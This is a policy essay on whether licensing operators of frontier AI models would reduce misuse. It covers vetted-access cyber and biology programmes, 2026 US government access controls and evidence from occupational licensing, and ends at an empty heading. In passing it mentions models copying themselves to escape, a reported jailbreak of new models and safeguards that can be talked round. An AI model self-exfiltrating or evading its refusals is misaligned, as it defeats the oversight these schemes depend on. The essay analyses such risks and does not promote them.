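# Would licensing the operators of frontier AI systems reduce misuse?

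## What an operator licence is and the argument for it

An operator licence is a permission that a person or organisation would need before using one of the most powerful AI models. The licensing body could refuse applicants and later revoke licences it had granted. Supporters hope licensing would keep these models away from people who want to do harm with them. By late 2026, AI companies and the US government were running partial versions of the idea. Most of the evidence on whether a full version would reduce misuse comes from outside AI.

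In computer security, for example, companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and find the weak points before a thief does. A tester and a criminal might send an AI model the same request, word for word, for a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a known software flaw. OpenAI has published an example of such a request to GPT-5.5, concerning a critical flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. In one outcome, the system flagged the chat and told the user to apply to a vetted-access programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In the other, the model declined to write the exploit and offered defensive help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions.

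Either way, the tester fares no better than the criminal. When OpenAI launched the programme, it explained that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" may be the first step towards a repair or a break-in, so the wording cannot settle the matter. A speaker describing the programme on The CyberWire (2026) placed security tasks along a spectrum. At one end is finding and fixing flaws, and the company wants as many defenders as possible to have that help. Writing exploits is towards the other end, where attackers gain more, but penetration testers need help with that too. People in the field call this dual-use work. The tester differs from the criminal in having a contract with the system's owner, which does not appear in the prompt. A licence would base the decision on who is asking rather than on the request.

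An operator is a person or organisation that runs a model for its own purposes or for its customers, as distinct from the developer that trained it. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint from May 2023, instead uses the word for companies that run data centres. Misuse is deliberate use of a model to cause unlawful or serious harm. It excludes mistakes, such as a lawyer filing a brief full of cases that a chatbot invented, and misbehaviour by the model itself, such as copying itself to another computer without instructions. People who propose licences often have all three problems in mind, but a licence that helps with one may do nothing for the others.

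A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The Center for American Progress calls the term "a moving relative benchmark". This is awkward for lawmakers because a model that can write dangerous exploits drops out of the class once better models appear, even though it can still write them. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, instead define a frontier model by its danger, as a highly capable general model that could have capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". They concede that this is too imprecise to write into a regulation. Another drawback is that the class keeps growing, because more models pass any fixed level of danger each year as the technology gets cheaper.

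### Licences and their neighbours

People use "licensing" loosely for several arrangements that differ in whom they apply to and whether anyone can refuse permission. Each arrangement has a familiar example in the rules for cars or banks.

| Arrangement | What it involves | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator licence | The user needs permission first, and an authority can refuse or withdraw it | A driving licence |
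| Developer licence | The maker needs permission to train or release a model; this says nothing by itself about who may use it | The approval a European carmaker needs before selling a new model |
| Certification | The user may earn a credential, but people without it can still do the work | An advanced-driving certificate |
| Registration | The user or maker goes on an official list, and nobody judges fitness | Registering a car in the owner's name |
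| Identity check | A supplier confirms who the customer is, without judging competence or purpose | A bank asking for a passport |

Certification can help an honest tester attract clients, but it keeps nobody out. Registration and identity checks keep out only people who won't give their real name and can't fake one. In practice, these measures and licensing overlap. Under the "know your customer" rule, as Microsoft describes it, banks not only check a customer's identity but also draw up a risk profile and watch transactions for suspicious activity. A company that did all this for AI customers, and closed the accounts it distrusted, would be running something close to a private licence.

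### Four things a licence can do

A licence can test competence. Just as a driving examiner checks that a candidate can control the car, an examiner of AI operators could check that a candidate knows where models go wrong. A 2023 essay in TIME bases its proposal on the courses and examinations that American service members must pass before they steer a ship or fire a weapon. Its example of a mistake that training would prevent is a lawyer relying on ChatGPT for a legal brief, which is accidental. A criminal can pass the same examination, and the training can make them slightly better at committing crimes.

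Screening for character or intent bears much more directly on misuse. The licensing body looks at criminal records, employers and stated purposes, and turns away applicants it distrusts. These are only proxies for intent, since a criminal with a clean record and a registered company can name a client just as the tester can. The US Federal Select Agent Program already screens people this way. It requires most individuals who hold or use certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections, and it adds security risk assessments intended to keep out bad actors. Anderljung and colleagues cite the program as a precedent for licensing AI developers, but a scientist who stores a pathogen seems to resemble an operator at least as much as a developer.

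A licence can also tie each use to a known person. The TIME essay suggests giving people who do especially sensitive work, such as designing biological agents, a unique identifier like a driver's licence number, so that courts and police could trace misuse to its source. This may also deter people who expect to get caught. But an identity check with good records would provide the same benefits without an examination or a background check, so only the benefits of those extra requirements should count in favour of licensing. And if someone steals a licence holder's account, the records will point to the licence holder.

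Last, a regulator can threaten to withdraw a licence. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the printed record of a hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham asks for an agency that issues a licence "and can take it away". He thought companies would behave if misbehaviour could put them out of business. The threat is strong against people who need the licence to earn a living, such as a penetration tester who may lose her trade without it, but it does little to deter someone who wants the model for a single large theft and never planned to renew.

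Three of the four functions work best on people who were never likely to commit serious misuse. Screening is the exception, but it depends on the licensing body detecting something the applicant has a strong reason to hide.

### Whom the proposals would license

Under most published proposals, the company that builds the model would hold the licence, so neither the tester nor the criminal would need one.

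At the 2023 hearing, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency would hold developers to safety standards, and he proposed testing, among other things, whether a model could copy itself and escape. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a review like the one the US Food and Drug Administration gives to drugs, in which the company must show that the benefits outweigh the harms. Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without permission. Christina Montgomery of IBM instead favoured rules for particular uses of AI, enforced by existing regulators. When Graham pressed her on whether a company should need a licence to produce such tools, she conceded that it might for some of them.

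Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology. She also doubted that rules for particular uses would be enough, since the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Altman replied that he wanted the licence for much more powerful systems still to come, and that the models of 2023 did not need it.

Microsoft endorsed Altman's call a week later and proposed also licensing the companies that run large AI data centres. Ordinary users would not need a licence, but for sensitive uses the data-centre company would have to know which customers were using the model, so it would check their identity.

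Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly a second one to develop it. They thought either licence was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and only where weaker measures looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified.

In September 2023 two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, announced a legislative framework, which Office of Sen. Blumenthal's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023) presents as a set of principles for later bills. Under the text, archived online as AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, would have to "register" with an independent oversight body. They would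 also have to maintain risk management, testing before release and incident reporting, so registration would in effect be a developer licence. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides licensing into stages, with possible licences for the owner of the computing hardware, for training the model and for deploying it, all of which companies would hold.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, comes a little closer to the user. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes three licences:

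- a training licence for developers whose training runs exceed 10^25 FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations in the whole run;
- a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 such operations a second, with a duty to know their customers;
- an application licence for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model, who would have to declare its purpose and sector.

The application licence applies to some operators. A firm selling an automated penetration-testing service would need one, but a tester who subscribes to the service would not.

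The most straightforward proposal for an operator licence came from Joshua W, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, and his co-authors, who called for an "AI driver's licence" for every user of an advanced system. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would handle audits and punishment. Applicants would prove their identity and take an online course and examination lasting perhaps five to twelve hours in total. The proposal leaves out background checks for the time being, because they would add cost and delay and make the policy harder to accept. Yet the licence is meant chiefly to reduce misuse, and screening is the function that bears most directly on people who intend it.

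The TIME essay does include vetting, but acknowledges that qualifications "may only complicate, not necessarily prevent" the plans of determined wrongdoers. The newest scheme of this type, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), sorts AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use the lowest tier, even anonymously. The middle tier would add registration and identity checks as capability rises. The top tier would be open only to vetted organisations with an approved purpose, and the provider would log their use and could cut off their access. Public regulators would run the tiers, whereas developers now decide for themselves. Toh and Jain also state that tiers do not eliminate misuse.

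American lawmakers have mostly pursued measures other than operator licensing. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a House bill from July 2026, would license the independent assessors who inspect the largest developers. The Hoover Institution notes that the June 2026 executive order on frontier models forbids reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

One reason to start with developers is that they are few and need enormous data centres, so a regulator can find them. Ball (2025) reports another argument from those who want to regulate models, which is that the burden of compliance falls on developers and users stay free to apply the technology as they see fit. A developer licence can also reduce misuse by obliging the company to build in refusals. But refusals that rely on the wording of a request stop the tester along with the criminal, and loosening them for one loosens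 them for both. An operator licence is an attempt to allow the tester's requests while still refusing the criminal's.

### The argument in six premises

The case for the licence needs all of the following.

1. A licence makes operators more careful.
2. The licensing body refuses people who mean harm, or the prospect of its checks deters them.
3. The people it refuses or deters cannot get the same capability elsewhere.
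4. The licensing body acts for public safety.
5. A material share of misuse passes through the access that the licence would cover.
6. The gain exceeds the cost.

These do not all carry the same weight. Refusal or deterrence (premise 2), the lack of a substitute (premise 3) and the share of misuse within the licence's reach (premise 5) multiply together. Let *s* be the share of all misuse, weighted by the harm it does, that passes through access the licence would cover. Let *d* be the part of that misuse whose perpetrators the licensing body refuses or deters, and *n* the part of what remains in the calculation whose perpetrators then find no adequate substitute. The fraction of misuse that the licence prevents by keeping people out is

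*s* × *d* × *n*.

If each of the three factors is one half, an invented figure, the licence prevents an eighth of all misuse. If two are nine tenths and the third is one tenth, it prevents about 8 per cent. High values for two factors do not make up for a very low value for the third, and if any factor is zero, the licence prevents no misuse.

Each could fail. If the criminal in the opening case passes the background check, or buys the login of someone who did, licensing does not stop him from getting his exploit. If the check stops him, he can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run without the developer's permission. The refusal then delays him by only an afternoon, provided that model is good enough for his purpose. And if most harmful use of AI consists of fraud and fake images made with ordinary consumer tools, even a flawless licensing system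 for frontier models would not prevent most of the harm.

Licensing would still have some benefit in each of these failures. A criminal who holds a licence still leaves records for investigators, and a worse substitute may slow or spoil an attack. But these gains are much smaller than the ones supporters of a licence have in mind.

The three quantities are also unlikely to be independent. A form and a fee will deter mostly casual offenders. A well-funded criminal group can invent a company to get past the check and can afford to run a downloaded model on its own machines. When weighted by harm, *d* and *n* are therefore probably both lower than a count of rejected applications would suggest.

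More careful operators (premise 1) could separately reduce misuse. A careful tester protects her password and notices when a client's story is implausible, so fewer criminals get in through her account, although her care does not change what they want. Even this gain depends on substitutes and on reach. A thief who fails to steal a licensed account is in the same position as one whose application failed, and may have the same alternatives.

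The motives of the licensing body (premise 4) affect both the benefits and the drawbacks of licensing. Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve established firms more than the public, could produce entry requirements that a large security company meets easily and a lone tester cannot, with no effect on criminals. Blumenthal and Hawley foresaw a similar risk and asked for strict conflict-of-interest rules for their oversight body's staff. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same work, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that licensing might be infeasible because it requires a dedicated agency and clear criteria that would take months or years to establish. At worst, according to the brief, licensing could damage public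 safety by impeding useful safety research and concentrating the market in a few rich companies.

That possibility also bears on premise 6 (cost). A licence could prevent some misuse and still do more harm than good. Testers who give up on the application won't find the flaws they would have looked for, and an attacker using another model may find them first.

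## The access schemes in force in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, penetration testers could apply for better access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Each company runs a trusted access programme, in which it vets customers and then offers them a stronger model, or fewer refusals, than the public gets. These programmes rest on contracts, and no law requires them, but they are the closest thing to operator licences in use. Anthropic has published its entry requirements in enough detail to compare them with a licensing board's.

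### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, requires no approval for everyday defensive work. Anyone can ask a generally available Claude model to review code or patch a known flaw. Approval is for work that the models' safeguards would otherwise block. Anthropic now offers three levels of access for such work, up from one. The middle level is named after red teams, groups that attack an organisation's systems with its consent to find weak points.

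| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
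| People covered | No default limit for organisations; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand is causing delays | None; Anthropic reviews every application with the US government |

Approval at any tier applies to recent models in three Claude families: Sonnet, Opus and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 differs only in its safeguards from Fable 5.1, which is on general sale. When a member of the public asks Fable 5.1 for a working exploit, the safeguards pass the request to a less capable Opus model, while a vetted Mythos user can put the request to the strongest model directly. Anthropic is therefore mostly licensing kinds of work, since anyone can use the same model for other purposes.

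Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion, and election interference. Every tier also prohibits requests with a stated malicious purpose, but this rule will not catch users who hide their intent.

Applicants first prove who they are. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Everyone describes the security work they do, and for Defense Access that is most of the process.

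Red Team applicants must also show that they attack systems professionally. An established testing firm can do this with one item in its own name, such as an accreditation from the industry body CREST or a recent credit for discovering a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. In-house teams need more evidence. A bank's red team would have to document the bank's security programme, perhaps with a recognised audit certificate or a scheme that has paid outsiders to report bugs for at least a year. It would also have to name its leader, confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide some evidence of skill, such as the testers' professional certificates or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

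The security conditions get stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, an organisation must use multi-factor authentication and replace its API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will need phishing-resistant authentication, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Red Team applicants also need company accounts, devices the organisation controls, restrictions on outbound network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

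Most of these conditions make it harder to steal or borrow an approved login, but they depend partly on trust. Anthropic's software enforces some of them, and a workspace stays inactive until it meets the technical requirements. For others, the organisation only attests that it complies. These include the background checks, which appear to be checks that an employer makes on its own staff. Anthropic does not publish a standard for them.

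Anthropic also retains approved users' data by default to monitor for misuse. It may narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. An applicant who fails can reapply after seven days and meanwhile keeps access to the generally available models and any lower tier already granted. The published rules include no appeal procedure.

### A small testing firm applies

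Suppose three penetration testers in Ohio set up a company eighteen months ago. Two hold the OSCP, a well-known certificate in offensive security. The firm has no accreditation and has not been credited with finding any flaw in the CVE list.

Its first obstacle is its subscription. The firm pays for a Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense Access, so it has to open an Enterprise account or one for Anthropic's developer platform. An administrator then submits a single application for the whole company. Without any of the proofs that established firms use, it falls under a separate set of requirements for smaller ones, and needs all four of these:

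- a business registration at least a year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.

The firm has all four, though this does not guarantee approval. The security conditions may take more effort than the paperwork. Three people who have been working from their own laptops will need company-controlled devices and a way to restrict outbound traffic.

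The firm then waits two weeks, or longer at present. It qualifies for Defense Access, so it gets that tier in the meantime. This lets its testers confirm that a suspected flaw is real, but they can't yet use Claude for a full penetration test.

The approval covers only the firm's own systems, so a firm that tests the security of clients' systems must apply again to register a "managed service". It must explain how the service runs and who operates the model, give a security contact, and name a company officer who signs off. Clients may receive finished reports that the firm's staff have reviewed, but may never prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Each additional service needs its own approval, and Anthropic can remove the firm from the programme if it serves a client before approval.

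Even if everything goes well, the firm needs two approvals and about three weeks. It would not have qualified by this route if one of its certified testers had left before it applied, or if it had been only six months old. But a single recent credit in the firm's name for a flaw in the CVE list could have replaced all four documents.

All this paperwork establishes that the firm exists, has clients and knows its trade, which are only proxies for its intentions.

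### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Daybreak Blue is for defensive jobs such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. Individual adults, businesses and governments can apply for it. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and controlled research into vulnerabilities. Only organisations can apply for Red, although OpenAI notes that some individuals may have it as an exception.

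The tiers also determine which models a customer can use with fewer refusals. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some other models, but an organisation needs Red approval for the same reduction on GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Red customers can use the versions built for cybersecurity. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, also requires a separate approval, and OpenAI verifies the customer's security setup before enabling it.

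OpenAI gives general factors rather than a list of accepted documents: identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor has little to do with whether an applicant is dangerous, and a firm that defends many other companies will presumably satisfy it more easily than a newcomer. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. A small firm would find it much harder to predict its chances with OpenAI than with Anthropic.

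The Ohio firm would also have to work out whether Daybreak's rules allow its business. OpenAI lets users test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation. But it also restricts Daybreak to internal use, forbids extending it to customers, and sends companies with customer-facing work to a separate partner programme. A paid test of a client's network, run entirely by the firm's own staff, seems to fit the rules, but a cautious firm would ask OpenAI first.

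### Biology

Both companies run comparable schemes for biologists, whose methods can be used to develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's Fable models block professional queries about biology and drug development, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirms that most researchers in these fields must make do with the Opus models for now. Approved professionals can instead use Mythos 5.1 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants when it launched the model.

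OpenAI's general programme is open to organisations whose research purpose fits their institution's mission. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires controls against insider threats, including a named person who oversees use of the programme. A customer that suspects misuse or unauthorised access must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. This gives the company some warning of diversion, in which access passes from an approved customer to someone who could not have obtained it directly. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

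OpenAI also has a specialised biology model, GPT‑Rosalind, which *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced in April as a research preview. Since 11 September, eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply for it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a further scheme, which offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already have an agreement with the company.

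### How close the company schemes come to a licence

Like a licensing body, both companies can refuse applicants, and Anthropic's cybersecurity rules and OpenAI's biology terms expressly provide for withdrawal.

The schemes only partly require permission before use. An organisation needs approval to use GPT-6 Cyber for anything, but most of the other permissions just reduce refusals on a model that the applicant could already use. A tester whom Anthropic turns down can still ask Fable to find flaws in a program, but not to help exploit them. This limit may be sensible because it burdens the fewest people, but it relies on the safeguards on the public version. A criminal who can persuade Fable to write an exploit despite those safeguards doesn't need to apply for permission.

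The bigger difference from a licence is that each scheme covers only one company's products. A user banned by one company can still apply to the other, and neither company's published cybersecurity rules provide for sharing refusals. Using a model without approval breaks a contract, so the usual penalty is losing an account, whereas someone who drives without a licence can be taken to court.

A government could close these gaps by requiring a single permission that covers every company's models. The US government has not done so, but during 2026 it became more involved in deciding who could use particular models.

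### From Project Glasswing to the June suspension

Anthropic itself chose the first users. In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a small group of organisations that secure widely used software. Anthropic later explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the purpose was to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. This is a more modest aim than keeping the capability from criminals permanently. It assumes that they will get it eventually, so a delay of a few months counts as success.

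On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. These partners would get the model early, to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

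A trusted partner therefore resembles the holder of a temporary licence, at least until the general release. Another part of the order aims to widen access, telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

Section 3(c), the disclaimer of mandatory licensing that the Hoover Institution pointed to, covers the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. These are all things that developers do. The clause does not mention "use", although a rule about whom a developer may supply would arguably count as a rule about distribution. The clause also limits only what officials can do under that section of the order, not any powers they have under other laws.

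On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, days after unveiling them. It probably had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, though a complete shutdown might have been the cautious choice anyway.

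The government's stated reason was that it had found a way to "jailbreak" the models, or get round their refusals, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers*. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former Facebook security chief, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry believed the action had a factual basis.

### Officials choose the users

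On 26 June the government allowed one of the two models back. AsiaOne reported that Anthropic could redeploy Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5 first was strange, because it has the looser safeguards and Anthropic had pitched Fable 5 as the safer version for the public. It makes sense only if officials trusted a short list of users more than a model's ability to refuse harmful requests from strangers, and the argument for licensing operators rests on the same judgement.

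The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 unnamed customers instead of the general public. It is not entirely clear whether the government had to approve these customers or was only told who they were. In its announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. AsiaOne reported that the administration had to approve the customers, and Gao (2026), in a Chinese-language report for the business outlet Yicai, wrote that officials approved them one by one.

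On 8 July, twelve days after GPT-5.6's limited release, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The export restrictions on Anthropic's models also largely ended after some weeks, but ERP Today's *life sciences AI* notes that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations.

In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies could use the latest models. Until then, according to the report, Anthropic and OpenAI had made those choices through Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' AI releases. That does not quite deny the report, which was about who could use the models rather than their release.

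### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that on 3 August a White House official confirmed it was complete but would not say what was in it or who had seen it. On 4 August officials went over the document with representatives of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The White House did not plan to publish it, and only companies in the process would learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

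Even the companies did not get a copy of the final version to keep, though they had commented on an earlier draft. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not let them scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting. They have had to rely largely on memory.

Outsiders know about the framework only through leaks. People who attended briefings told Axios, for an earlier *Scoop* (2026), that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. It does not cover open models or restrict them after release. During the 30-day review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Various officials would take part, with no single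 office in charge.

The sources could not tell Axios which organisations would become trusted partners, or whether a foreign government could be one. That is the most important gap for anyone who wants to treat this as a licence. An applicant to Anthropic at least knows which certificates to send, but an organisation that hopes to become a trusted partner has no published criteria to meet. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this suits the large companies that have read the rules.

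CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or who has access to it.

Meanwhile, the government's role in choosing users had become routine. In August, Anthropic announced that it was working with the government to extend Project Glasswing to protectors of critical infrastructure who meet strict security requirements. It released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations at launch, and was coordinating with officials on when others could have it. The October rules for Specialized Access made joint review a standing arrangement.

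### Temporary and voluntary, or a licence in fact

OpenAI described the June restrictions as a temporary step towards a wider release within weeks, and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The White House calls its framework voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for lawmakers from 9 July, also describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight while stopping short of formal licensing. It treats the voluntary design as a possible weakness, because dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part or the government defines covered models too narrowly.

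Critics say the arrangement is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the events of June proved what its author had argued when Trump signed the order, that it really created an involuntary system of licensing. The Center for American Progress, which usually has very different politics, came to the same conclusion in August. It argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do, because the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every other developer. OpenAI accepted the government's request exactly two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly described the arrangement to Yicai as a system of "soft compliance", in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides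 that its model is a security risk.

Members of Congress objected mainly to the lack of rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that she later argued such decisions belong in a civilian agency where people can see and question them. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and the grounds for the action against Anthropic.

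*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, an article from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes a position in between. It argues that the order ruled out an "FDA for AI", an agency that would review models much as Gary Marcus proposed in 2023, but also created what such an agency would most need, a government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous.

The critics are right that in June the framework was voluntary in name only. Export controls are compulsory, and a company that had just watched a competitor lose its two best models would have been reckless to treat a request as optional. The critics' case is weaker for the months since. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks, and nobody outside the process can tell whether developers are penalised for staying out. If a large developer declined the review and released its model anyway, the government's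 response would settle much of the argument, but none of the critics cites such a case.

Most of what they describe is also a developer licence, because it is permission to release a model. Officials acted more like a licensing body for operators when they controlled who could use GPT-5.6 for those twelve days, and when they limited Mythos 5 to approved organisations. The clearest continuing example is Specialized Access, under which Anthropic, in consultation with the government, must approve a power company's testers before Claude will help them run test attacks on the grid.

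## Does a licence make practitioners more careful? Doctors, electricians and pilots

Anthropic asks a small testing firm for professional certificates and proof of recent work, and a licensing board would probably do the same. Such requirements are based on the assumption that people who have passed a test work more carefully than people who haven't (premise 1). There is little direct evidence about AI operators, but plenty about other occupations. More than a fifth of employed American civilians held a licence in 2016, compared with under 5 per cent in the 1950s, and economists have studied for decades whether licensing gives the public better work.

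### Why licensing could raise quality or lower it

The economic case for licensing starts with buyers who can't judge the quality of what they are buying. George Akerlof described the problem in 1970 using second-hand cars. Suppose three electricians do work worth $300, $200 and $100 to a householder, and won't work for less than $240, $160 and $80 respectively. A householder who can't tell them apart will offer only the average value, $200, so the best electrician leaves the trade. The average value then falls to $150, so the second electrician leaves too, and only the worst remains.

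In 1979 Hayne Leland applied this reasoning to professions such as medicine, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect U.S. Consumers and Workers?* explains. A minimum standard can stop the unravelling. If a licensing board bars only the worst electrician, the average value rises to $250 and the other two stay. A licence may also lead weaker practitioners to train until they meet the standard.

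But some people who could do the job will not pay for the courses or sit the examination. The Center cites an estimate that licensing cuts the share of workers in an occupation by 17 to 27 per cent. *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* (Kleiner, 2017) puts the resulting rise in prices at 5 to 33 per cent. Some householders will put off the repair or do their own wiring, so the average house may be less safe even if the average licensed electrician is better than before. Licensed workers also face less competition, which gives them less reason to try hard.

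Akerlof's argument does not fit AI operators very well. His buyers suffer from their own ignorance, but when a careless operator lets a thief use its account, the victims are mostly strangers. Even a client who could judge a tester perfectly would have little reason to pay extra to protect those strangers. The case for requiring care therefore resembles the case for driving licences, which protect pedestrians as well as passengers.

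### Midwives in the early twentieth century

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from American midwives. In 1900 most women gave birth at home, attended by either a doctor or a midwife, and most states let anyone work as a midwife. Because one person was responsible for the mother, researchers can connect deaths to attendants more easily than in a modern hospital.

Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to require midwives to hold a licence. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, compared maternal deaths before and after these laws with deaths in states that had not changed their laws. They adjusted for population, the number of doctors, other health policies, and the quality of water and milk. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. Midwives attended only about 40 per cent of births before the First World War,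 so deaths among their patients may have fallen by around 18 per cent, if licensing did not change how many women used them.

The researchers also checked for other explanations. Deaths had not begun to fall before the laws passed. Sepsis and tetanus deaths among other people did not fall in the states that adopted licensing, though they should have if hygiene had been improving everywhere.

The size of the effect varied with the type of law and the place:

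| Group | Estimated change in maternal deaths |
|---|---|
| States with the least demanding licences, often just basic instruction from a nurse or health officer | 5% fall |
| States that required an examination | 5% fall |
| States that required a diploma from a midwifery school | 13% fall, though the extra fall could be chance |
| Towns and cities | 9% fall |
| Rural areas | 4% fall, which could be chance |

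Requiring midwives to pass an examination seems to have added nothing to basic instruction. Mississippi had no examination, and officials there judged an applicant's character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. A surviving examination paper from Wisconsin has 12 questions, such as how to recognise kidney trouble in a pregnant woman. A writer in 1920 described the instruction in South Carolina as consisting "principally of what not to do", along with simple rules of cleanliness. Many midwives may have needed only that, because infection during childbirth was a leading cause of death and clean hands helped to prevent it.

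The larger fall in cities fits accounts from the period that officials enforced the laws more strictly there. In New York City, inspectors could examine a midwife's home and equipment at any time. But cities differed from the countryside in many other ways, so enforcement may not fully explain the difference.

This is good evidence, but states chose when to pass their laws, and some may have made other, unrecorded efforts to protect mothers. The study also cannot separate the effect of better training from the effects of removing the worst midwives or forbidding midwives to use forceps or drugs.

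A modern study is less encouraging. Kiser (2024) used birth records from 1989 to 2021 to study states that began licensing midwives who had no nursing qualifications. Home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent, and she found little evidence that the health of mothers or babies changed. However, the two studies do not test quite the same thing, because these laws gave families more choice of midwife, whereas the early laws restricted it.

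### Doctors' exam scores and their patients

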